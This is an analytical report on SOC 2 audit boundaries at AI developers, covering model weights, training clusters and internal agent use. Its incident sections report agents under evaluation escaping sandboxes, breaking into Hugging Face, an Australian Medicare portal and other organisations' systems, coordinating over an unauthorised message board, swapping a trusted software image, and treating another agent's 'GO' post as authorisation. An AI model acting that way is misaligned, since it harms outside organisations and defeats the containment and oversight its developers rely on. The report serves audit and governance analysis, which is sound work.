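Researchers probably fall under several of the controls that SOC 2 auditors test because they work for the company. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to an international questionnaire, describes security training for new staff, yearly refreshers for everyone and a dedicated insider threat team. OpenAI also reviews its records of significant incidents when it gathers evidence for SOC 2. Samples from such company-wide records may well include researchers, although the staff groups in the 2022 report did not.

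OpenAI's research environment and its API probably also share a staff login system. In June 2024, OpenAI based the identities for its research environment on Microsoft's Entra ID, a directory of accounts. It didn't say whether staff who run the API use the same directory, but companies rarely keep two directories of employees.

Suppose a researcher resigns, and an auditor testing how the company handles departures includes them in a sample of 25 people who left that year. The auditor finds that the company disabled the researcher's account the day they resigned. This is evidence about access to the training cluster, because nobody can log in to it with a disabled account. But the test doesn't show whether the researcher had copied an automated service's key or left a job running with its own permissions, or how much access they had before resigning.

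AccessManager, OpenAI's service for granting access, illustrates the same limit. OpenAI could make the service's rules strict or flexible depending on the resource. An auditor of the API could confirm that the service works and test the rules for production without looking at the rules for research storage.

More recent restrictions on staff also protect customers to different degrees. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had introduced biometric access controls and limited employees to projects they had clearance for. A fingerprint reader on an office door protects everything behind it, including equipment that staff use to run customer products. A SOC 2 auditor has less reason to test project clearance, because it mainly protects research secrets and OpenAI has promised customers little about those.

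Experiment code is less likely to come into the audit this way. The multi-person approval that OpenAI described in 2024 covered the code engineers used to set up the clusters, but not the scripts researchers ran on them. If researchers and product engineers share a code repository, the auditor would examine who can log in to it and whether its settings enforce review. The auditor would then sample changes to the API's code and could ignore the experiments.

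### What an auditor checks when a new model goes live

Releasing a model moves it from research into an audited product, so the release is a change under criterion CC8.1 in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020).

For such a change, an auditor would probably start with the ticket, the written record of the request. According to SOC2Auditors' *SOC 2 for AI companies*, an online guide, the ticket should contain the approvals, test results and a plan for reversing the change. The company should also be able to show that a data scientist can't put a model into production alone. Auditors might also check that the approved file is the one that went live. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends that companies sign model weights and validate them before deployment. A digital signature would reveal any change to the file after approval.

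An auditor can do all of this without learning how the company trained the model. CC8.1 covers changes that a company "develops or acquires". A business that buys a finished model can satisfy the criterion by testing and approving it, without access to the seller's training records, and an AI developer's product team could treat its own research department much like an outside seller. The criterion also ties changes to the company's objectives. OpenAI's known promises to customers concern customers' data and access to it, so the auditor has little reason to ask how the model was trained.

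The best argument for extending the boundary to include training is that training is a model's equivalent of building software. Auditors examine software build pipelines, and METR included its own in its boundary. Someone who tampered with the training data could plant a behaviour that pre-release tests didn't catch, and the release ticket would still show no problem.

The comparison is limited because a reviewer can read a source code change before the pipeline builds it, but nobody can review an entire training dataset that way, so developers rely heavily on testing the finished model. The comparison does support keeping a record of which run produced the released file and who could alter the file between the end of training and release. An auditor could ask for this record without examining the rest of the cluster.

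Some advisers expect SOC 2 auditors to examine how a model was trained. SOC2Auditors says auditors commonly pick a model in use and request the exact dataset, code and parameters behind it, under both the processing integrity and security criteria. Baker Tilly also puts approved training data and records of retraining under processing integrity. OpenAI's reports for 2025 and 2026 omit that category, so its auditor did not have the criteria most likely to lead to questions about training. Whether Anthropic's report includes the category is unknown.

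### Conflicting advice on scope

Firms that advise on SOC 2 usually tell companies to keep the boundary small. CertPro's *How to Define Your SOC 2 Audit Scope* recommends excluding systems that do not affect customer data, so that the report satisfies buyers at the lowest cost. SOC2Auditors warns that including "internal R&D sandboxes" (separate areas for experiments) wastes months of work and a lot of money on systems irrelevant to the customer's service.

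The same guide warns that excluding the training environment would leave a gap serious enough to destroy the report's value to informed customers. But in its example of a company that sells a fraud detection API, the boundary contains only the production environment, the people who manage it and the process for updating the model. A few paragraphs later, the guide lists training environments among the components to include. This inconsistency makes the advice hard to follow. The guide also swaps the numbers of the criteria on malicious software and anomaly detection, so it isn't fully reliable on them either.

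The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards, is more explicit. In its guidelines of 22 June 2026, it tells auditors to "Confirm model training environments, data pipelines, and deployment infrastructure are within audit scope." This instruction is for audits of companies that develop, train and distribute models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Alliance also tells auditors to compare a company's list of models with its training job logs, which requires access to records from the research side.

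The two sides partly have different companies in mind. A fraud detection firm may well train its model on customers' transactions. CertPro's rule would then include the training environment, because it affects customer data. The same rule would leave out a pre-training run on web text and licensed data, which doesn't affect customer data. The Alliance's instruction makes no such distinction. It makes most sense if customers depend on the model itself as well as on the handling of their data, because then the environment where the company trains the model matters too.

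SOC 2 doesn't settle which view is right, because management defines the service and the commitments. The Alliance's guidelines don't bind an accountant carrying out a SOC 2 examination either. They are for auditors who check companies against the Alliance's own list of AI controls. These auditors collect any existing SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports and check what they cover. If the SOC 2 report covers only the API, it is still valid, but the auditors would need other evidence about training.

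The guidelines also came out eight days before OpenAI's latest SOC 2 period ended, too late to have much influence on that report. Anthropic says it works with the Alliance on controls for the AI industry, so it probably knows the Alliance's position, but that isn't evidence that its SOC 2 auditor follows that position.

A company that wanted to include training and exclude sandboxes would have trouble separating them. One cluster may run hundreds of small experiments and also the run that produces next year's product, and researchers can't always tell in advance which run will succeed. In 2024, OpenAI described its research workloads as diverse and rapidly changing. A more workable boundary might include only the runs that led to a released model. The auditor would then have to rely on records that could predate the audit period, and the company would need to keep them for every run because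 it can't always know which ones will lead to a release.

### An intruder who starts in research

An attacker who breaks into a research machine may be able to move on to production and take customers' data. This is an argument for including research systems in the boundary, even if the audited service never uses them.

Research systems can put the service at risk, but that alone doesn't place them inside the system as the AICPA defines it, because something can threaten a service without being necessary to it. Criterion CC6.6, on outside threats, already gives the auditor a reason to test the connection between research and production.

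That answer is weaker where the two sides share an identity system. Suppose an attacker takes over the account of an engineer who maintains the research cluster and also administers the company's login directory. The attacker can then create an account with production access, which the barrier between the two environments will accept as valid. The directory is inside the boundary because production staff need it to log in. Administrators' control over the directory is also inside, even when they work mainly on research. A careful auditor would therefore examine this engineer's account but could still exclude the research cluster.

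OpenAI has treated movement between its internal networks as a danger. On 18 August 2026, after a security incident involving its own agents, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had removed "potentially vulnerable shared services" from its research environment and reduced standing privileges (access rights that are always in force). It also reported adding controls so that one compromised workload alone could not give unauthorised access to the internet or to "other internal networks".

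OpenAI didn't say whether those other networks included production, or whether production had used any of the shared services. It is therefore unknown whether an intruder could have reached customer data from research before the changes. OpenAI made the changes in the weeks before the announcement, so most or all of them probably came after 30 June, when its latest SOC 2 period ended. If the auditor tested the connection between research and production for that report, it tested the older arrangement.

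Stronger isolation also makes the risk of intrusion a weaker reason to audit research systems. If a break-in on a research cluster can't spread to production, an auditor concerned with customer data has less reason to examine the cluster, however valuable its models are.

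## Internal use of models and the agent incidents of 2026

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model before or apart from any release to customers. The users may be staff or automated agents. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under internal training or evaluation had broken into other organisations' computers.

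None of those agents was serving a customer. Many readers would still expect such incidents to count against a company in a security audit, so they are a good test of where the system boundary lies. For each one, we can ask whether an auditor could still give a clean SOC 2 opinion, meaning one with no material reservation. An opinion can be clean even if the report lists tests in which a control failed.

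### Why internal use carries no commitment of its own

Internal use of models for research and testing is probably outside the audited systems of both companies, though this is an inference. Service commitments are promises to customers. An OpenAI researcher who asks an unreleased model to debug a training script isn't a customer, so if the model ruins the script, OpenAI hasn't broken any commitment that a SOC 2 auditor would consider. The same is true of an agent taking a cybersecurity test. The API can also run without these internal uses.

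The standards don't require that result. METR's audited platform is internal, only METR operates it, and METR set the commitments itself. OpenAI or Anthropic could likewise define its internal model service as a system and have an auditor examine it. Whether either has done so is unknown.

Internal use can also involve promises to customers. For example, a support engineer might paste a customer's failed API request into an internal chat with an unreleased model. The request is customer data, and OpenAI promises business customers not to train on their data by default. Even though the model is unreleased, the auditor then has reason to ask who can use the chat tool, where it stores conversations, and whether those conversations can end up in training data.

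### Agents that write and approve production code

Internal use of a model falls within the system boundary when an agent changes code that customers depend on. That code is part of the audited system, so changes to it fall under CC8.1, the change management criterion, which doesn't require a human author.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared code in May 2026. The figure is Anthropic's own count of merged code in general, not of changes to its audited products, so Claude's share of those changes may be higher or lower. If it was also about 80%, an auditor who sampled 25 of that month's product changes would have found about 20 written by Claude.

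An engineer might ask an agent to fix a bug in the filter that keeps business customers' text out of training data. Under a common control, nobody may approve their own change. If the agent works under the engineer's account, the records list the engineer as the author, so a second engineer has to approve the fix. If the agent has its own account, the records list the agent as the author, so the engineer who assigned the task can approve it. Both changes pass the control, but only the first requires two people. An auditor who compares authors with approvers won't see the difference unless management wrote the control with agents in mind.

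A company may also let an agent approve changes. If the control calls for review by a colleague, the auditor would probably record an agent's approval as an exception. If management instead writes the control to let an automated reviewer approve low-risk changes, the auditor would test whether the reviewer ran on each change and who can edit its instructions. The auditor would find it harder to test how many errors the reviewer misses, especially if the same model wrote the code and tends to overlook its own mistakes.

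The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's account of the July attack, gives a little evidence on automated reviewers. OpenAI sells a feature called auto-review, in which one model checks another's riskier actions before they take effect. After the attack, OpenAI ran auto-review over records of its agents' actions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This doesn't show that an automated reviewer could replace a second engineer, because breaking into another company's servers is easier to recognise as dangerous than a subtle bug in a data filter.

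The attack also shows why an agent should not decide for itself whether it has approval. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that one agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems looked unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. For production code, a safer control is a merge system that refuses any change until a listed account has approved it. An auditor can test such a system the same way for people and agents.

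### Agents that hold production credentials

Companies also give agents credentials, for example to read server logs during an outage. An agent with credentials to production is a user of the audited system, even if the model behind it is unreleased. The AICPA's points of focus for CC6.1 already include identifying and authenticating software as well as people. CC6.3 calls for access based on roles, with consideration of least privilege, which means giving no more access than a task requires.

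These ideas also apply to agents, but some of the usual tests don't work for them. Many companies review access every quarter by checking a list of accounts. An agent that ran for twenty minutes in February won't be on the list in March. The auditor would learn more by examining the service that issues the credentials, including its rules for who can start an agent with production access and how soon that access expires.

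Shared credentials are another difficulty. Before July 2026, many workloads in OpenAI's research environment used the same credential for an internal package service, so a list of accounts would have shown a single entry for all of them. Agents could install software from the service, but they also used it to leave messages for each other, which OpenAI hadn't intended. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads. It is unknown whether agents with production access at either company share credentials.

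Before the July attack, OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of its models in "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage". A SOC 2 auditor could test this control, for instance by checking what happened after each alert. It is unknown whether OpenAI's auditor did so, or what the unmonitored minority of agents could reach.

We can therefore infer that agents' changes to product code fall under the audited change controls at both companies. The public record doesn't show how the auditors treated agents' accounts, or whether management listed any agents in its description of the system.

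### Three incidents

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Three other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agents | OpenAI's | OpenAI's | Anthropic's |
| When it happened | 18 June 2026 | 11 to 13 July 2026, with earlier events from May | April 2026 at the earliest |
| When the company knew | By 12 August | 20 July | 24 July |
| What the agents were doing | Internal training and evaluation | Cybersecurity evaluations | Cybersecurity evaluations |
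| Company's latest known SOC 2 period | Incident inside it | Attack after it, earlier events inside it | Period unknown |

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to answer research questions from published statistics, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health body. It then broke into a statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, which was 18 June in California.

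In *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI apologised for this and for its response. According to the statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands on the portal, wrote files to it, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It did not access individual patients' records.

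The incident happened during the period covered by OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report, which ended on 30 June. The agent was probably outside the system boundary, because it was being used in internal training and evaluation and wasn't part of any product. OpenAI's service commitments are to its customers, and Services Australia was harmed as the owner of a website. Even if it was also a customer, the harm didn't come through anything it had bought. The auditor could therefore give a clean opinion despite the incident.

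The best argument against this answer is that OpenAI's monitoring tools missed the access. Its security team had documented the access by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, and only because the Hugging Face attack had led the company to search its old runs. If the same tools also monitor the API's servers, the auditor would have reason to ask, under CC7.2 on detecting anomalies, whether they would miss an intruder there. If they monitor only research systems, the failure is much weaker evidence about the audited service. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the tools cover the API's servers.

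The answer would change if the agent had run on machines that also served customers, if it had used credentials that gave access to production, or if management had extended the audited system to include research since 2024. The audit would then cover the controls meant to keep agents within their tasks, and an auditor who knew about the incident would have had to account for the controls' failure.

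OpenAI's later conduct falls in the next SOC 2 period. On 10 September, about four weeks after documenting the access, it emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in a statement eighteen days later it listed credentials among the things retrieved. If OpenAI uses one incident process for the whole company, the next auditor might examine how it investigates and reports incidents, including this one. The promise to notify customers of data breaches still wouldn't apply, because Services Australia was not affected as a customer.

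Other incidents may matter more to customers. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported from a hearing on 6 October that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If an agent had reached one of these organisations through the organisation's OpenAI account, or had taken data the organisation had entrusted to OpenAI, that incident would be much closer to the audited service than the Medicare one.

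### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and of a research model it didn't intend to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and looked for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

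Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, counted about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes from 7 to 13 July. Sandboxes are sealed-off environments meant to keep each agent apart from other systems, but the agents used the unauthorised message board to share what they found.

According to OpenAI, the attack "had no impact on OpenAI's customer data, product functionality, or availability". The agents escaped through a package service that belonged to the research environment. Both points make it likely that the incident was outside the audited system. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research also investigated, but their work does not verify OpenAI's statement about customer data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days at OpenAI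 spent studying how the models had behaved.

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack shows that a SOC 2 report can cover a model's use in products without covering its other uses. OpenAI sells the model through products that are in scope, but the agents in the evaluation ran without the classifiers and with reduced safeguards. An auditor who examined the model as customers use it would have learned little about how it ran in the evaluation. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the ChatGPT product's settings and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

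The agents came closest to the audited system on 19 July, six days after the main attack. They gained administrator control of a research cluster and obtained access tokens for OpenAI's cloud-hosted secret storage and identity management services. It is not known whether production relied on the same services. If it did, those services were inside the boundary, and so was part of the incident. Reaching a shared service wouldn't by itself break a promise to customers, but it would give the auditor a reason to check what the tokens gave access to.

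Agents had also replaced a trusted software image in the research package service with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any internal workload ran it. If product teams had used that service to build their software, this would have been an attack on the production code, and the auditor would have had to consider it under CC8.1.

The attack came after 30 June, but several earlier events fell within the SOC 2 period. By 26 May, agents were getting unauthorised internet access through the package service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator credentials for the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that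 OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

If OpenAI keeps one queue of security alerts for research and production, an auditor sampling the year's alerts could have picked the one from 27 June. The record would show that the tool raised an alert and that staff investigated it and made a decision. A control that requires staff to investigate every alert would pass, even though the decision turned out badly. An auditor might examine the decision more closely under CC7.3, which covers evaluating security events, but would still ask whether it endangered OpenAI's commitments to API and ChatGPT customers, which it probably didn't, based on what was known in June.

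A clean opinion for the year to 30 June could therefore be consistent with the attack. It would be much harder to defend if the weaknesses that agents exploited in research had also existed in production during that year, because the attack would then be evidence about the audited period even though it came later.

### Events after the period ends

Under the AICPA's attestation standards, an auditor must ask management about significant events between the end of the examination period and the date of the report, and look for evidence of them. The auditor doesn't extend the tests of controls past the end of the period. A later event can affect the opinion if it reveals a weakness that existed during the period. Even if the event had a new cause, management may need to disclose it so that the report doesn't mislead readers.

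METR stated that no significant incident had affected its services in the 137 days between the examination date and the auditor's signature.

After signing, the auditor has no duty to keep investigating. But an auditor who later learns of a fact that existed at signing and might have changed the report must respond, possibly by revising it. The Medicare access is such a fact if the auditor signed without knowing about it. The auditor would have to decide whether it mattered to the opinion, and for the reasons above it probably didn't.

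The order of events therefore depends on when OpenAI's auditor signed:

| Date of signature | What OpenAI knew about its agents |
|---|---|
| 1 to 19 July | A compromised research package service, taken offline on 5 July |
| 20 July to early August | Also its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack |
| 12 August or later | Also the access to the Medicare portal |

The report's issue date is unknown because OpenAI's public notice gives the period covered but not the date of signature. The notice links to a product list first published on 28 July, which would fit a report issued around then, but OpenAI could have added the link later. Earlier reports suggest a longer wait. Insight Assurance took 109 days after the period ended to sign OpenAI's report for late 2022. Even a 43-day wait after 30 June would have put the signature on 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the Medicare access.

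If the auditor signed the report after 20 July, OpenAI's management had to tell the auditor about the Hugging Face attack if it could significantly affect the matters under examination. Management might have argued that it couldn't, because the attack started in research and did not reach customers' data. A cautious auditor would probably have wanted to hear about it anyway, since the agents had reached tokens for cloud identity services. A customer with access to the report can check its date and whether it has a section on subsequent events.

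Customers who want information about July before the next report usually have to rely on a "bridge letter", in which management states whether the audited controls have changed since the audit period ended. No auditor checks the letter. OpenAI could truthfully write that its product controls had not materially changed even if it had rebuilt much of its research environment's security.

### The breaches during Anthropic's evaluations

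After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, across six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and each was trying to find a piece of hidden information in a fictional company's network.

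Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside partner that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

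Anthropic writes that these evaluations run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its "sensitive internal systems or customer data". This is the clearest statement either company has made about separating an evaluation environment. It does not mention SOC 2, but it supports a fairly strong inference that the infrastructure is outside the audited system. The separation applies to the evaluations in this review, and other kinds of evaluation may run elsewhere.

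Anthropic hasn't published the period its SOC 2 report covers, so we can't tell whether the incidents fell within it. The earliest incidents date to April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July. An auditor could have issued a clean opinion between those dates, before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incidents. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusion either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

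On the known facts, a clean opinion could also be justified here, because the organisations were harmed as outsiders rather than as customers, and Anthropic's promises about customer data were apparently unaffected.

The incidents could most plausibly fall within the audit under CC9.2, the criterion on vendor risk, because Irregular is a vendor. It is probably not a subservice organisation, since Claude's API would run without it. But if Anthropic uses one process to assess all its vendors, the auditor could have sampled the assessment of Irregular along with those of suppliers that handle customer data. Anthropic now promises "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors, which suggests it thinks the earlier checks were too light.

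Anthropic also wrote that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. If Anthropic applied its audited product controls to these environments, an auditor would have more reason to examine the evaluations. The evaluations would still fall outside the system boundary unless management described them as part of a service or made pre-release evaluations one of the controls on changes to its products.

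The answer would also change if outside investigators found that the evaluation infrastructure could reach Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR that would give METR access to all the transcripts, and a later Anthropic post still described the review as planned. The transcripts could contradict the claim of separation if they recorded a model reaching an internal system, but they can't show that no model could have reached one.

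## Audits that could cover weights, training and internal use

OpenAI or Anthropic could ask an accountant to examine its model weights, training clusters and internal use of models under the profession's existing standards. Management chooses which system the audit covers and which promises the system is tested against, so a wider audit mostly requires management to choose differently, which it could do in four ways.

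| Way to widen the audit | What the accountant would examine | Who could read the result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New commitments in the existing SOC 2 report | Protection of the weights that serve customers | Customers and other approved readers | Training clusters and unreleased models |
| SOC 2 report with added AI criteria | The same system, with extra controls on models | The same readers | Anything management leaves out of the system |
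| Separate report on the research environment | Training clusters, research storage and evaluation jobs | A small approved group | The handover to production, and internal use elsewhere |
| SOC for Cybersecurity report | The security programme of the whole company or one part of it | Anyone | No tests or results |

### A promise to protect weights

The smallest change would be to add one sentence to management's commitments, such as "We prevent unauthorised copying of the weights of every model we offer through the API, including by employees with access to them." The auditor would then have to judge the controls on access, movement and monitoring against that commitment. Encrypting data in transit protects customers' documents but would do little to fulfil the commitment, since a thief can encrypt stolen weights too.

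The company could also give the auditor evidence of whether it would detect slow theft of a model's weights. Its staff could send a harmless file of the same size out of production gradually over a month and record when, if ever, an alarm goes off. The auditor would inspect the record. If no alarm went off, a Type 2 report would probably list an exception, and customers would learn of a weakness they can't find out about now.

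If the company promises "appropriate measures to protect our models", almost any control will satisfy the promise, but an auditor can test controls against a promise that names the attackers, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does.

A company may not want to promise customers that it will protect its model weights, because after a theft customers could claim a breach of contract even if their own data was untouched. Management could avoid this by making the protection of weights a system requirement instead of a customer commitment. The auditor would still judge the controls against that requirement.

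Under either version, the audit would not cover the research copies. A thief needs only one copy of a model and will prefer the least protected. If management extended the promise to "every copy", it would also have to extend the system boundary, because an auditor who examined only the API couldn't support an opinion on the other copies.

### A SOC 2 report with added criteria

An accountant can examine a system against other criteria alongside the AICPA's. The Cloud Security Alliance has long combined SOC 2 with its own list of controls for cloud providers, and its 2026 attestation scheme for AI does the same with a list of AI controls.

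An audit under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines for model developers would go well beyond the common criteria. Auditors check that training environments are in scope and that each type of model has a security baseline covering it from data collection to retirement. They check that the company signs and tracks checkpoints, the unfinished versions of a model saved during training. They look for tests against extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by sending it many queries, without needing its file. They expect a new assessment at least once a year and check whether the company fixed the problems found in earlier ones.

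These additions don't necessarily widen the boundary. If management still defines the system as the API, an accountant could apply many of the AI controls to the API alone, unless the scheme's rules prevent it. So a buyer who sees AI criteria in a report should still check which machines the accountant applied them to.

Some of the controls are also poorly suited to the 2026 incidents. For example, signing a weights file doesn't reveal whether someone has copied the file. For agents, the guidelines start with whether a model can act as one and what guardrails are built into it, such as refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI had deliberately weakened such safeguards in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, so the containment around the agents mattered more than the model's own guardrails.

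Outsiders could learn from the Alliance's public registry that a company has such a report. But the registry's entry for Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate omits the scope, and a similar entry for a SOC 2 report would not help them find the system boundary.

### A separate report on the research environment

An AI developer could have its research environment examined as an internal service, as METR did with its platform, with researchers as the users. Management might commit to limiting each researcher's access to the weights their project needs, and to confining agents to approved networks. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor could sample access grants over the year and check that they expired on time, or compare the network traffic of a sample of agent jobs with the list of approved destinations.

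The audience for the report is less obvious. A SOC 2 report is meant for people who use or depend on a service, and a training cluster has no outside customers. Cloud partners that host the models, government testing bodies and the company's own board would all find it useful, and they could agree to stricter confidentiality terms than thousands of API customers could. The company could also publish a SOC 3 version for everyone else.

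Two reports can leave a gap where the systems meet. Suppose the research report covers a model's weights until they leave research storage, the API report covers them once they reach production storage, and an automated account copies them from one to the other. If both system descriptions treat that account as the other system's responsibility, no auditor checks who controls it. Management should name the transfer in at least one description.

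Audits could also miss internal use. Employees may chat with an unreleased model through a service that runs on neither the research cluster nor the customer API. A report limited to research infrastructure would not cover that service, even though it gives many staff access to the company's newest model.

### SOC for Cybersecurity

SOC for Cybersecurity began with AICPA proposals in 2016. Journal of Accountancy's *Cyber risk management* describes two drafts. One gave management a framework for describing a company's cybersecurity risk management programme. The other revised the trust services criteria so that accountants could use them for both these programmes and SOC 2. The accounting firm PwC supported the revision but warned that readers might be confused about how the new examination differed from a SOC 2 examination.

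In SOC for Cybersecurity, management starts with the organisation rather than a service, and describes the main types of sensitive information the organisation creates, collects or stores. An AI developer could hardly do that honestly without mentioning its model weights, and a training cluster can be in scope even if the API doesn't depend on it.

Anyone can read the report, but it doesn't list the accountant's tests. The accountant states that the controls were effective against the company's own cybersecurity objectives, and readers must trust that the accountant examined the clusters thoroughly enough. In a company with tens of thousands of machines, a sample might include very few research machines. Management can also limit the examination to one business unit, so readers should check that it covers the whole company.

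A cybersecurity programme mainly protects the company's own information and systems. If an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into somebody else's servers, the company may have lost nothing. To bring such incidents into the examination, management would need to set an objective covering the harm its systems can do to others.

### A sample boundary statement

The following illustrative statement would put weights, training clusters and internal use inside a SOC 2 system. Neither company has published anything like it.

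> The system trains, stores, evaluates and serves the Company's models, for customers and for the Company's own staff and agents. Its infrastructure includes the servers that answer API requests, the training clusters listed in Appendix A, all storage that holds model weights, and the network connections between them. Its software includes the code that trains and runs models, the services that grant access, and every automated agent that holds credentials to that infrastructure. Its people include the engineers, researchers, contractors and vendors' staff who can reach the infrastructure, and a named employee responsible for each agent. Its procedures include starting a training run, granting access to weights, moving weights between environments, testing a model before release, and stopping an agent. Its data includes customers' requests, the models' answers, training data, and model weights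 from the first saved checkpoint until deletion. The system excludes copies of weights on platforms that cloud partners operate, and training runs below the computing budget in Appendix B, unless they load weights from a larger run. The Company prevents and detects the unauthorised copying, alteration or use of weights, including by people and agents with authorised access, and confines agents to the networks their task requires.

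Experiments are hard to separate from the runs that lead to products. The computing budget in the exclusions addresses this because researchers know in advance how much computing power they have requested. The exception for jobs that load larger models is necessary because even a small experiment on a finished model can expose all of its weights.

The phrase "from the first saved checkpoint" prevents management from arguing that weights enter the system only on release. The statement excludes partners' copies, which is a weakness, but a reader can see the exclusion and ask the partner for its own report.

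If the last paragraph were left out, an auditor could visit every cluster in Appendix A and still judge the controls there only against the company's promises to API customers.

### Cost and secrecy

A wider audit costs more, so most advisers recommend a narrow one. Much of the expense would be the time researchers spend explaining a fast-changing cluster to the auditor and keeping records of every large run. Cost is a strong objection to a full Type 2 examination of research in the first year, but a weak one to a promise about the production copy of the weights, because the auditor already examines the machines that hold it and the company already operates most of the controls. A company could start with that promise, add a Type 1 report on research, and have the research controls tested over a full year once its records were good enough.

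One objection to these audits is that their reports could help an attacker. AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. For model weights, they have a better reason than usual to refuse, because a description of how a company detects theft could also help a thief avoid detection.

An audit report can leave out much of the sensitive detail. It can confirm that an alarm went off during an exercise without giving the threshold that triggered it. The auditor needs only the records of who could reach the weights and what left the network, not a copy of the weights. Sensitive evidence can stay on the company's premises so that the auditor's files don't become a target.

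A SOC 2 report that goes to thousands of customers will probably leak eventually, so a list of network controls on a research cluster belongs in a report for a small group. The company could publish the auditor's opinion without the list.

### Criteria written for AI

None of the current trust services criteria are specific to AI, so a company might reasonably ask what an auditor would measure its training systems against. The existing criteria are adequate for theft, because copying model weights without permission is a failure of controls on access and data movement, just like copying a customer database. They are much less helpful for assessing whether an agent will stay within its task.

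The AICPA has proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria that would merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add others (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). New points of focus would cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), disclosure of AI-generated output, management of training data, and risks from automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

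Two of those topics, data poisoning and the management of training data, would give auditors a reason to look at training. None of the seven specifically covers theft of weights or a developer's own use of unreleased models. Points of focus are also only illustrations. If the AICPA adopts the draft largely as it stands, auditors will have better questions to ask about training, but management will still decide whether the training cluster is part of the system.

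The new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies could adopt them earlier. If OpenAI keeps its July-to-June periods and doesn't adopt them early, its first report certain to use them might cover the year to June 2029.

A second proposal could affect boundaries more directly. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the AICPA asked in November 2026 for comments on new criteria for the system description. Anyone who wants clearer boundaries could respond by asking for a required list of exclusions. If the list included a line such as "the system does not include the clusters on which the company trains its models", customers of both companies would no longer have to infer whether those clusters are covered.

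The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have also announced an assurance certification outside SOC 2. The partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. The obvious customer is a business about to let an agent handle its invoices, and it is much less clear that a reviewer would look at the cluster where the agent's model was trained.

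### The profession's own warnings about quality

A wider system boundary adds little assurance if the examination is careless. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported that accountants who perform SOC examinations feared for the service's credibility because technology vendors were flooding the market with promises of faster and cheaper reports. The accountants warned that high volume could reduce quality and objectivity.

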